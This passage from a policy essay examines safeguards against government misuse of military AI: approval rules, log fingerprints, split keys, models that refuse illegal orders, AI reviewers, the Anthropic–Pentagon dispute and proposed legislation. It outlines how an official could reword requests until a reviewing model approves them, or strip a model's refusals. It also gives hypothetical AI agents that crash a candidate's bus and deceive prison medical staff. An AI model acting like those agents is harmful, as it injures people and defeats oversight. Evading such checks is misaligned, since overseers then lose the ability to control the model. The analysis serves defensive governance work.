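Even so, procedures against misuse could adopt parts of the memo. If approvers had to send an outside inspector written reasons whether they approved or refused a request, refusals would leave the record that the FBI never kept, and neither choice would be easier than the other. The 30-day rule also avoids treating silence as consent, because it sends an unanswered request up the hierarchy. This puts pressure on a slow approver but still requires somebody to decide.

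### Paying for fewer checks

The least labor-intensive way to reduce delay is to reserve strict approval for a few uses. Suppose a ministry sends 100,000 requests to AI systems each month. If three approvers each spent 20 minutes on every request, the work would take 100,000 hours, or about 625 full-time staff. If only 200 of the requests involved the domestic use of troops, files on citizens or models without guardrails, strict approval for those would take 200 hours. Reviewers could then read 1% of the other requests afterwards, at ten minutes each, in about 170 hours. The whole procedure would need the equivalent of two or three full-time staff.

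This resembles an approach that Forethought proposes for research inside AI companies. By default, staff could do work that has both good and bad uses, and reviewers would later compare the logs with each person's official duties. Projects that used more computing power would need more signatures. Forethought wants to keep the burden small for political as well as practical reasons. It expects burdensome rules to be harder to introduce, and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove on the grounds that they hold everyone back.

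Time limits can reduce the delay caused by approvals and keep exceptions short. An approver might have 12 hours to answer before the request moved to a named deputy, and an emergency permission might lapse after a day. The memo on counter-drone equipment allows interim and time-limited approvals while officials complete the paperwork. NSPM-11 also limits exceptions for agencies that need to keep working with a supplier whose repeated conduct conflicts with the directive's policy. An exception lasts for at most a year, and the agency's head must personally report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. A government that accepts these requirements for contracts could also accept a time limit and a written report for waivers of its surveillance rules.

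Emergency routes need practice. Stix and colleagues recommend that staff do exercises before they get access to powerful models, and that companies and governments write emergency plans together. The ministry could hold a drill at night to find out whether the duty judge answers the phone. If the judge takes three hours to call back, the ministry would have reason to add a second judge before the next flood. It could also send its approvers a few fake abusive requests each year and count how many they sign.

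Eoyang argues that suitable guardrails would keep military AI working as intended by protecting the armed forces from hackers and from their own disturbed or disloyal members. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every delay caused by a safeguard is wasteful. A commander might welcome an alert about a soldier stealing data, even if the alert system slows some searches. But commanders have less reason to welcome a check on their own orders, so her argument supports only part of the procedure.

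### Where the cheaper version fails

Reviewing a sample works best against repeated abuse. If reviewers read a random 1% of queries, an officer who makes 200 abusive queries has an 87% chance of having at least one reviewed, compared with 1% for an officer who makes only one. Other AI systems could read every query, but they would find the abusive one only after the officer had the answer, and a single answer can contain a list of forty addresses.

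Forethought acknowledges that delayed review helps significantly only where an abuser needs many bad responses, and that in the military even one might lead to catastrophe. It concludes that armed forces should not deploy AI until the systems are far more robust than those of 2025, but governments have already begun deploying it. The alternative to waiting is to require advance approval wherever one answer could do serious harm, which lengthens the list of strict cases and slows the procedure.

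Whoever writes that list will also miss things. An official can describe a search for politicians as a test of the address database, and a new model may be able to work out where people live from electricity bills that nobody thought to restrict. Updating the list after each surprise helps against later attempts at the same trick.

Some military uses happen too fast for anyone to approve each action. A swarm of drones may arrive within minutes, and a cyberattack can spread faster than a person can read a request. In these cases, approvers can only set limits in advance on the targets, the area and the duration. Such limits work well enough for shooting down missiles but less well for cyber operations, because the tools that trace an intruder through a network can also trace a journalist, and nobody has time to check whom the operator is tracing.

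A long war would put the most pressure on the emergency route. The ministry could renew a one-day permission every morning for two years, as President Bush renewed his surveillance programme about every 45 days. Requiring the legislature's consent after, say, the fifth renewal would force a public decision. But during a war the legislature might well agree each time, and by then most of the ministry's staff would have learned to work without the other two signatures.

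## Can the AI system itself enforce the procedure?

A written rule works only while people follow it, and busy people often don't. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) studied six AI systems that officials or companies use to watch, check or target people, in countries ranging from the Netherlands to China. They used public investigative journalism, audits, procurement notices and leaked screenshots to trace each system through ten stages, from the first idea through purchasing and testing to its present state. They noted which features helped those in charge coerce people or escape scrutiny.

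Two of the cases involve safeguards much like those in the ministry example. The Israeli army used a system called Lavender to select suspected militants in Gaza as targets. The army says that analysts checked each target against international law and its own directives. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts trying to meet performance standards spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough only to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one analyst could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. The system reportedly had an error rate of about 10%, so around 100 of those targets would be mistakes, and checking the target's sex would catch only the mistakes that involved women.

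The other case is Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras read number plates in more than 6,000 cities. Police have to enter a reason for each search, but investigators found that the reasons were often too vague for an auditor to use. Flock itself cannot detect when a user abuses the system.

The study can't show how often such safeguards fail. It covers only six systems, several of them notorious, and the researchers looked for features that enable abuse, leaving those that prevent it for later work. The account of Lavender rests mainly on one magazine's investigation. One of the six cases ended better, with Amsterdam dropping a model for detecting welfare fraud after tests showed it performed worse than the existing process. Still, the two failures fit the FBI's experience, where a menu of stock reasons had little effect but a change in the software's default had a large one. Sania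 and colleagues conclude that developers should build safeguards into the system instead of relying on users to comply.

### Locks, logs and fingerprints

The simplest built-in safeguard is a line of code that blocks any search with fewer than two approvals, but an administrator can delete that line. Encryption is harder to remove because engineers can split the key to the citizen files among the approvers.

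Suppose the key is the number 7. An engineer picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three approvers one point on it: 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3. Any two approvers can draw the line and find the 7. One approver alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three approvers, the engineer uses a parabola. Real systems apply the same principle to enormous numbers. If the engineer destroys the original key, an administrator who deletes the approval software still can't read the files.

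The procedure is vulnerable after the approvers agree, because somebody could then copy the key or the files. The approvers should therefore send their shares of the key to a machine in another agency, which unlocks the files, runs the one approved search and returns only the answer. The same arrangement could protect a model without guardrails from misuse.

Logs need a different tool, a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a very different one, so the string serves as a fingerprint. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so an official who alters the record of a search has to recompute every later entry. If an inspector outside the ministry receives the latest fingerprint every hour, the recomputed log won't match the fingerprints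 the inspector already has. The official could still destroy the whole log, but the inspector would notice. These measures don't cover activity that the software never logs, such as the FBI's uncounted filter.

A fingerprint can also show whether anyone has changed a model. The inspector records the fingerprint of the approved version and compares it with that of the one in use. Retraining the model to remove its refusals would change the fingerprint. A routine update would too, so the ministry would have to register each new version. The check should also cover the model's standing instructions and the filters around it, since an official can change the model's behaviour through either. A match proves only that the model is the approved version, which could already contain a hidden flaw.

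A rigged computer could report the old fingerprint while running a different model. One answer is to build the check into the hardware. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article by four legal scholars, suggests chips that won't run any AI agent without a certificate, much as an iPhone's hardware lets Apple decide which apps people can install. Congress could then require the government to run its agents only on such chips, which would make whoever issued the certificates the most important approver in the system.

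### Models that refuse illegal orders

The certificate in that proposal would show that an agent obeys the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that in high-stakes settings, especially government, the law should require developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal orders. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do their boss more harm than good.

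In one scenario, set in 2032, a president struggling for re-election secretly orders a team of military hacking agents to kill her opponent. The agents take over his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers. Human hackers might have refused, leaked the order or worried about prison.

In a less dramatic example, a prison warden punishes a prisoner by withholding his medicine, and the prisoner loses his sight. He can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law. If an AI agent ran the prison and deceived the medical staff into withholding the medicine, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The agent isn't a "person" under that law, the state may be immune, and the staff didn't know the order was false. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, more than forty scholars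 discussed the proposal at the workshop, and few disputed that the threat of liability would deter the government's AI agents less than its human ones.

*Law-Following AI* therefore puts the main check before deployment. An agency would have to show that an agent reliably follows the law before giving it government power. Congress could also declare any official act by an untested agent void. That would work for a warrant or a regulation, but it couldn't undo physical harm, such as a bus going off a bridge. The agent could give more weight to the Constitution and the law against murder than to the rule against jaywalking, and it could sometimes act despite a small risk that its action was illegal.

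Legal skill is no longer the main obstacle to having an AI system enforce the procedure. In 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams, and by 2025 its o3 model was earning several A+ grades. Today's models are stronger still. But anyone who holds a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse, so its refusals protect the public only as long as access controls prevent tampering and fingerprint checks detect it.

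### When the law is in dispute

Abusive orders often come with a legal argument, as the 2001 order for warrantless interception did. An AI agent that accepted the executive's reading of the law would have intercepted the calls without objecting.

The agent could instead rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach a conclusion that no court would accept and act on it throughout the government. *Law-Following AI* also considers having the agent predict what a court would decide. This would tie the agent to an authority that most people accept, although many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The developers would also have to stop the agent from counting a bribed judge, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon as a reason to expect a favourable result.

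It is uncertain whether Congress could impose either method. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers, and a law requiring AI agents to ignore them might intrude on that power. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave the question open. They also worry about concentrating power in the courts, since one district judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. They suggest using a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country instead.

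Some of these difficulties shrink if the agent has to refuse only in clear cases. Suppose an agent had worked for the South Korean army on the night of 3 December 2024. The constitution lets a president declare martial law, so it was hard to judge whether this declaration was valid, and courts took months to settle the question. It was much easier to judge whether soldiers could legally drag lawmakers out of the chamber to prevent a vote. The agent could have refused that order and passed the harder question to a human lawyer, preferably one the president had not chosen.

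Other abuses would look lawful to the agent even if it knew the law perfectly. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, gives an example in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post giving his personal opinions. If AI agents replaced the staff of the tax authority, its leaders could order audits of their political enemies. Each audit might be proper in itself, and the agent carrying it out might be unable to tell why that taxpayer was chosen, whereas a human inspector who follows the news would recognise the names.

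*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover actions that are harmless when a person takes them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer may lawfully read one critic's public posts, but a model could read those of every critic in the country. In an autocracy, an AI agent that follows the law would also enforce the autocrat's laws more thoroughly than any human official.

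### When AI does the approving

Human approvers are slow, so a ministry will be tempted to let AI do their work too. No inspector has time to read all 100,000 of a ministry's monthly requests, but a reviewing model could, and it could check the last as carefully as the first. It could also compare each request with the user's earlier ones and catch a plan that someone had split into harmless-looking parts.

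However, using four copies of one model as approvers is little safer than using one. Four people who each independently refuse 20% of abusive orders would together stop 59% of them, but four copies with the same instructions will nearly always give the same answer, so they would stop little more than 20%.

An official can also keep rewording a request until the model accepts it. If each new version has a 1% chance of fooling the model, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 versions will work. A human lawyer would become suspicious long before that. The software could lock the account after a few refusals, but that won't help if the official can practise on a private copy of the model.

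Models from several suppliers are less likely to share a fault, but one minister could still control them all by writing their instructions. Barak warns that AI could give a government a bureaucracy loyal to whoever controls the models' training or prompts, with nobody who would leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order. Replacing the approvers with such models would remove the people whose reluctance the procedure relies on.

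Barak also thinks AI can expand oversight as much as it expands surveillance. That depends on who runs the reviewing model. If a court or an outside inspector runs it, the minister can't rewrite its instructions. The ministry could also let the model flag requests for human review but not approve them, so a search for politicians' addresses would still need the same signatures. The model would then check every request without reducing the number of people who have to agree.

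### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that supplies a model is outside the chain of command and trains the model before any ministry receives it. A dispute in 2026 tested how far a supplier can use that position.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions conflicted with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January order that AI contracts allow any lawful use. The dates up to March come mostly from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

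| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump and Hegseth announce on social media that they intend to remove the company from the federal supply chain |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk" |
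| 6 March | The Pentagon orders Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days |
| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco sets aside the designation under one statute |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion under another, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes the request |

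The courts disagreed because the two statutes define the risk differently. The statute in the San Francisco case applies only if an adversary might commit sabotage or subversion, and Judge Rita Lin held that enforcing contract terms in good faith was neither. Lin also found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

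The statute in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

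The Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly and honestly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

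The majority's reading could count against suppliers of law-following AI. A supplier that trained a model to refuse unlawful orders would also be restricting what the model does, and so would "manipulate" it in the same sense. The Pentagon would still have to show that excluding the supplier was reasonable. That would be hard if the model had refused only to commit obvious crimes, but much easier if the Pentagon and the supplier disagreed about what the law allowed, especially since the court resolves ambiguities in this statute in the government's favour.

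Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The administration replied that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

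The Pentagon still relied on Anthropic's Claude models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". Michael also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits would be much wider than the two in the court's account, and they make the Pentagon's complaint easier to understand.

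### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time of the break with Anthropic. Barak describes its main terms:

- The Pentagon will not use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance inside the United States, including by analysing commercially available data about people there.
- It will not use them to direct lethal autonomous weapons.
- OpenAI will not, for the time being, work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and will announce any change.
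- OpenAI can build in its own safety systems and station its own engineers with the customer.

The first two limits closely resemble those Anthropic had insisted on, and Barak doesn't explain why the Pentagon accepted them from one company and not the other. The contract leaves out domestic agencies such as the FBI and ICE, and it doesn't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. Barak was pleased with the terms but thought it too soon to declare victory, because the real test would be whether OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring worked.

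Barak argues that those safeguards don't have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance. The reasoning is sound for a search through a million people's records, which would take so many requests that even an imperfect filter would stop many of them. It is weaker for the forty politicians, because a single answer might contain all their addresses.

A supplier also sees little of what happens on a classified network. On its commercial service, a company can keep conversations and look for a user who spreads a suspicious plan over several weeks of innocent-looking questions. If the contract forbids the company to retain data, as government contracts often do, it can only judge each request as it arrives. It has no records to examine later or to give a journalist or court that asks what happened. Engineers with security clearances may see more, but they could go to prison for telling the public.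 Barak makes the same point about the NSA, whose overreach might have stayed secret without Edward Snowden.

### Who may switch the model off?

A supplier that discovered abuse would now have few ways to stop it. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company or adversary can block or degrade an AI system on which troops depend, and that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out, or send an update that adds a new refusal without that approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

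The government has good reasons for wanting this. The White House memorandum traces the public's trust in the armed forces to an unbroken chain of command that begins with the democratic process, and the head of an AI company is not elected. A supplier that could switch off an army's planning system during a war could demand almost any price for leaving it on. An enemy who broke into the supplier's network could also switch it off. Even someone who distrusts the present administration might not want a company's directors to decide which military operations the next administration may carry out.

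But the supplier may be the only party outside the chain of command that knows what the government wants to do with the model. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, a disagreement over contract language became a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and two courts examined the dispute. Few approvers inside the Pentagon could have done that and kept their jobs. Anthropic could also afford to refuse, because a $200 million contract is small for a company that the stock market valued at almost $2 trillion in November. A small firm that sells mainly to the armed forces would find refusal much harder.

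The Pentagon could still get powerful AI after the refusal, because other companies were willing to supply it. A government with several suppliers is like an official who can ask four lawyers in turn until one signs off. Suppliers would be a stronger check if the law set the same minimum limits for all of them, so that the Pentagon could not choose the most compliant one.

A court, rather than the government or the supplier, could have the power to suspend a model in use when the supplier or an inspector brought evidence of abuse. The government could check the model's fingerprint to confirm that the supplier had not altered the model after delivery, and an inspector could check it to confirm that the ministry had not removed the model's refusals. NSPM-11 calls for protection against companies and adversaries, but not against officials who remove a model's refusals.

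## Can leaders set the procedures aside?

A clerk in the defence ministry has to follow the rules on AI because the clerk can't change them. The minister can change some of them, and a president can change most. This leads to the most serious objection to internal usage processes:

1. The people best placed to use military AI for coercion are at the top of the executive.
2. Those people can repeal the rules, suspend them, have a lawyer explain them away, or replace whoever would object.
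3. Anyone prepared to seize power or jail opponents is prepared to do that too.

If this is true, procedures restrain only the people who pose less danger. Forethought recommends many such procedures but concedes "a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of these mitigations" while seizing power.

The objection that leaders can set the procedures aside applies fully only to leaders who control the rules. Forethought expects AI-enabled coups to come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and of these only a head of state can rewrite a presidential memorandum. A general plotting against the president has to break the rules or get around them, so the people whose approval the rules require still matter.

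### Repeal and emergency powers

A president can repeal a rule with one signature if a president made it alone. Trump ended NSM-25 that way, as he had ended the strike rules of two predecessors. At Homeland Security, an official can waive a ban without repealing it.

An emergency declaration lets a leader bypass a rule without changing it. In February 2019, after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, Trump declared a national emergency there. The declaration activated a law on military construction, which the Pentagon used to move $3.6 billion from other building projects to the wall. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the necessary two-thirds. The original National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency without the president's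 agreement, but Congress changed the law after the Supreme Court struck down a similar power in 1983.

Courts have been a stronger check when leaders used emergency powers openly. In 2025 Trump took command of state National Guard troops under a law meant for invasions, rebellions and laws that a president cannot otherwise enforce. He sent them to Los Angeles and tried to send them to Chicago, and California and Illinois sued. A federal judge found that the troops in Los Angeles had illegally done police work, and in December the Supreme Court refused to let the Chicago deployment go ahead while the case continued. The states could sue because they knew about the deployments, but citizens would probably not know if a ministry used an emergency clause to open all their files.

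According to Lawfare, presidents are likely to rely on emergency powers more often as AI produces faster security threats. Rules for AI will therefore need to define emergencies narrowly and have someone other than the leader decide when one ends.

### The interrogation memos

In 2002 the CIA wanted to use harsh interrogation methods on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed was a senior al-Qaeda figure. A 1994 statute made torture by American officials abroad a crime, so the CIA's lawyers asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel what interrogators could legally do. The executive branch treats that office's opinions as binding.

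The office answered on 1 August with two secret memos, drafted largely by John Yoo, who had also justified the warrantless interception programme. In one, the office argued that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. It added that the statute could not constitutionally limit interrogations the president ordered as commander-in-chief. In the other, it approved ten methods, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month.

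The memos protected the interrogators because the department that wrote them also decides whom to prosecute, and it could hardly charge people for following its own advice. The more general memo leaked in June 2004, and Jack Goldsmith, who by then ran the office, withdrew it. In 2005 the office approved harsh methods again in new secret memos. President Obama told officials in January 2009 to stop relying on them. Although the ban on torture had stayed in force throughout, a criminal investigation ended in 2012 without charges.

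A similar memo could conclude that searching for forty politicians is "authorized" surveillance under NSPM-11. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, the research agenda Lawfare published, lists the growing use of the office's opinions to "effectively immunize legally dubious actions" as one of the current strains on the rule of law. It asks which reforms of the office the Constitution would allow but does not propose any.

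Some officials did resist. Alberto Mora, the navy's top civilian lawyer, objected to interrogation methods that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had approved for the prison at Guantánamo Bay. In January 2003 Mora warned that he would put his objections in a signed memo, and this threat led Rumsfeld to suspend the approval the same day, at least temporarily. When the Pentagon reopened the question, the armed forces' senior uniformed lawyers also objected in writing. The next year Congress barred Pentagon officials from interfering with those lawyers' independent advice.

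### Replacing the people who object

Hegseth dismissed the holders of those posts in the army, navy and air force in February 2025. He said that they were not "well suited" to advise on lawful orders and that he wanted no "roadblocks". The 2004 law protects their advice but not their jobs, so it did not prevent the dismissals.

The administration has a reasonable argument that an elected president needs advisers who will help carry out a new policy. But a lawyer who blocks an order looks like a roadblock to the person who gave it, whether or not the order is lawful. The dismissals aren't evidence that the new lawyers give worse advice, but the new lawyers can see that they might be dismissed too if they object. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that some members of Congress consider the firings of top military leaders politically motivated.

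Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies, had more legal protection. Before removing one, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, including the Pentagon's, with no notice and no reason beyond "changing priorities". He called it "a very common thing to do", and his lawyers later argued that the Constitution lets a president remove such officials at will.

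Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes held that Trump had obviously broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could send the notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again. The notice requirement might have given Congress a month to react, but the court could not restore that month after Trump had ignored the requirement.

| Route | Case | What it took | When the public learned |
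|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Biden's strike rules, 2025 | The president's signature | Weeks later |
| Emergency | Border wall, 2019 | A proclamation | At once |
| Secret opinion | Interrogation, 2002 | Two memos from one office | After 22 months |
| Replacement | Inspectors general, 2025 | Emails | Within hours |

These cases largely support the claim that leaders can get rid of the rules. None of the four required a vote in Congress.

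### Why a leader might keep the rules

Leaders who might misuse AI won't necessarily remove the rules against it first. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters start out wanting much more moderate amounts of power, so small obstacles may still put some of them off early. These obstacles deter ministers less than they deter FBI agents, because ministers have aides to fill in the forms. But a minister still runs the risk that a lawyer asked to sign will tell others about the request.

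Removing a rule can also warn people that a leader plans to abuse military AI. Suppose one leader in 20 has such plans. Of those who do, 80% would scrap the approval rule, and 10% of honest leaders would scrap it too, for ordinary reasons. An observer who sees the rule scrapped should then raise the estimated chance of abuse from 5% to about 30%. But if the rule is so tiresome that half of all honest leaders would scrap it, the estimate should rise only to about 8%. A burdensome procedure is therefore easier to remove, and its removal is weaker evidence of planned abuse. When Trump repealed NSM-25, he could point to delays that many officials did find frustrating, so outsiders could infer little about his intentions from the repeal.

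A leader can't drop a rule alone if someone else shares control over it. Forethought gives government oversight and technically enforced terms of service as examples. Terms of service look like a weaker safeguard now than they did in April 2025, since the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over its terms and found other suppliers. It would be harder for the Pentagon to replace the courts or Congress, which provide government oversight.

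Leaders also have some reason to restrain their successors. The New York Times reported in November 2012 that Obama's officials had hurried to write rules for drone strikes before that month's election, in case Mitt Romney won and inherited a programme without clear limits. The work slowed after Obama won, and the rules appeared the following May. This is good evidence that uncertainty about the next election can make a government write rules, but not that the rules will last, because the next president replaced them. A leader who intends never to hand over power has no such reason to write rules.

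### When both the rule and its removal are secret

Voters can't react when leaders set aside a rule the public has never heard of. Only insiders are then warned, and they may be few and may know only some of the facts. In 2004 James Comey and his colleagues forced changes to the warrantless surveillance programme by threatening to resign, but only after officials who had initially been excluded learned what it involved.

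Secrecy also weakens the argument from succession. A president could suspend a secret rule for three years and restore it on the last day in office. The next president would then be bound by the rule without knowing it had been suspended.

Software defaults are harder to set aside. A system that requires two approvals blocks a user who has only one, whether or not the public knows about the requirement. To remove it, a leader has to instruct technicians, and each of them is a possible witness. As AI takes over the technicians' work, however, a single administrator could be the only possible witness left.

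When a rule is secret, sharing it with another branch constrains the executive only if that branch holds something the executive needs. Eight members of Congress with a copy of the rule can complain only in private when the president breaks it. But if the surveillance court holds part of the key to the citizen files, the president can't open them by signing a memorandum. He would have to persuade the court or order engineers to build a second database, which would take time and create more witnesses.

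### What a statute would add

A president who wants to repeal a statute has to persuade Congress. A statute also changes what courts will let a president do. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ordered him to return them, and he complied the same day. In the opinion that later courts have relied on most, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

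Congress can also attach penalties. If it forbids spending on a particular use of AI, an official who knowingly spends money on it can go to prison. Congress can also impose lighter penalties, such as those in the Senate's draft of the 2027 defence act, which would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to Field.

But presidents or their lawyers went against the torture statute, the surveillance act of 1978 and the law on inspectors general while all three were in force. A statute on military AI would need prohibitions clear enough to leave a sympathetic lawyer little room to reinterpret them, and a remedy that works before the harm is done. For example, it could delay an approver's dismissal until the 30 days' notice ended, so that the approver stayed in the post and the system kept blocking unapproved searches during that time. The administration would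 probably challenge such a law as an intrusion on the president's power to remove officials.

### What Congress has done

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its duties include setting out "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" against misuse of advanced AI, as Patell and Guest note. But the committee consists of defence officials and can only propose limits on a department run by its members' superiors.

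Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 that would set limits directly.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (March) | Slotkin | No autonomous killing without human authorisation, no AI spying on Americans, no launch of nuclear weapons by AI |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (June) | Gillibrand | Senior written approval for high-consequence systems |
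| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (June) | Schiff | Limits on AI in weapons and surveillance |
| Responsible AI in Defense Act (June) | Coons, Reed | Maximum use of AI, with human control and no mass surveillance inside the United States |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (July) | Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs | Human oversight of lethal force |

Senator Gillibrand's bill comes closest to an internal usage process. According to her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), the defense secretary would have to designate certain nuclear, targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber uses as "high-consequence". An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would then have to approve each system in writing, after realistic tests. This requirement would cover the planning model that the current directive on autonomous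 weapons leaves out. But the ministry official could still use an approved system to look up forty politicians without seeking further approval.

Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its limits on autonomous killing, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. The secretary would have to do so in writing and could not delegate the decision. Congress would get notice within five days, though the important details could be in classified annexes. This waiver is much tighter than Homeland Security's because only one named person can grant it and another branch must be told.

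The House bill adds a check on the quality of approval. For five years, commanders would have to verify any AI-generated target with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). An analyst with 20 seconds for each target could not meet that requirement. Missile defence would be exempt.

Bills like these seldom pass on their own, but the annual defence act nearly always does. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons–Reed bill into its draft of the 2027 act, along with parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would make the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement, require a way for operators to intervene, and require systems to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon,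 but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The draft's provisions on domestic surveillance matter most for misuse at home. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that they would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Arms Control Today considers these protections less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. Both can be right, since a ban can be broad but lack detail, which leaves more for the Pentagon's lawyers to interpret.

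BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon has said its own guidelines already prohibit mass surveillance and autonomous decisions to kill. If so, a statute would add few restrictions and would stop a later secretary from dropping the guidelines. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin said that limits would not have entered the committee's basic text if they were controversial.

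The act has stalled for other reasons. Senate Democrats blocked debate on 14 July over the war with Iran and the size of the budget, and the House passed its own version eight days later. That version sets up a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Staff have been negotiating a joint text since September. The law firm Holland & Knight judged in mid-November that the act would probably still pass, though not before December, in The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The AI rules aren't on the firm's list of major disputes. That may mean they are safe, but negotiators can drop a section without a public vote.

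Trump could veto the result. He vetoed the 2021 act, and Congress overrode him. If the two chambers don't finish before the new Congress meets in January, all these bills lapse and their sponsors have to start again, this time with Democrats in control of both chambers.

### Who can look inside a classified programme?

A law against misuse does little if nobody outside the executive can learn of a violation. The new majority will be able to issue subpoenas, and the White House has begun to prepare for them. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to consult his administration about requests from Congress and to withhold communications the White House considers privileged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Agencies also need White House approval before agreeing to testify.

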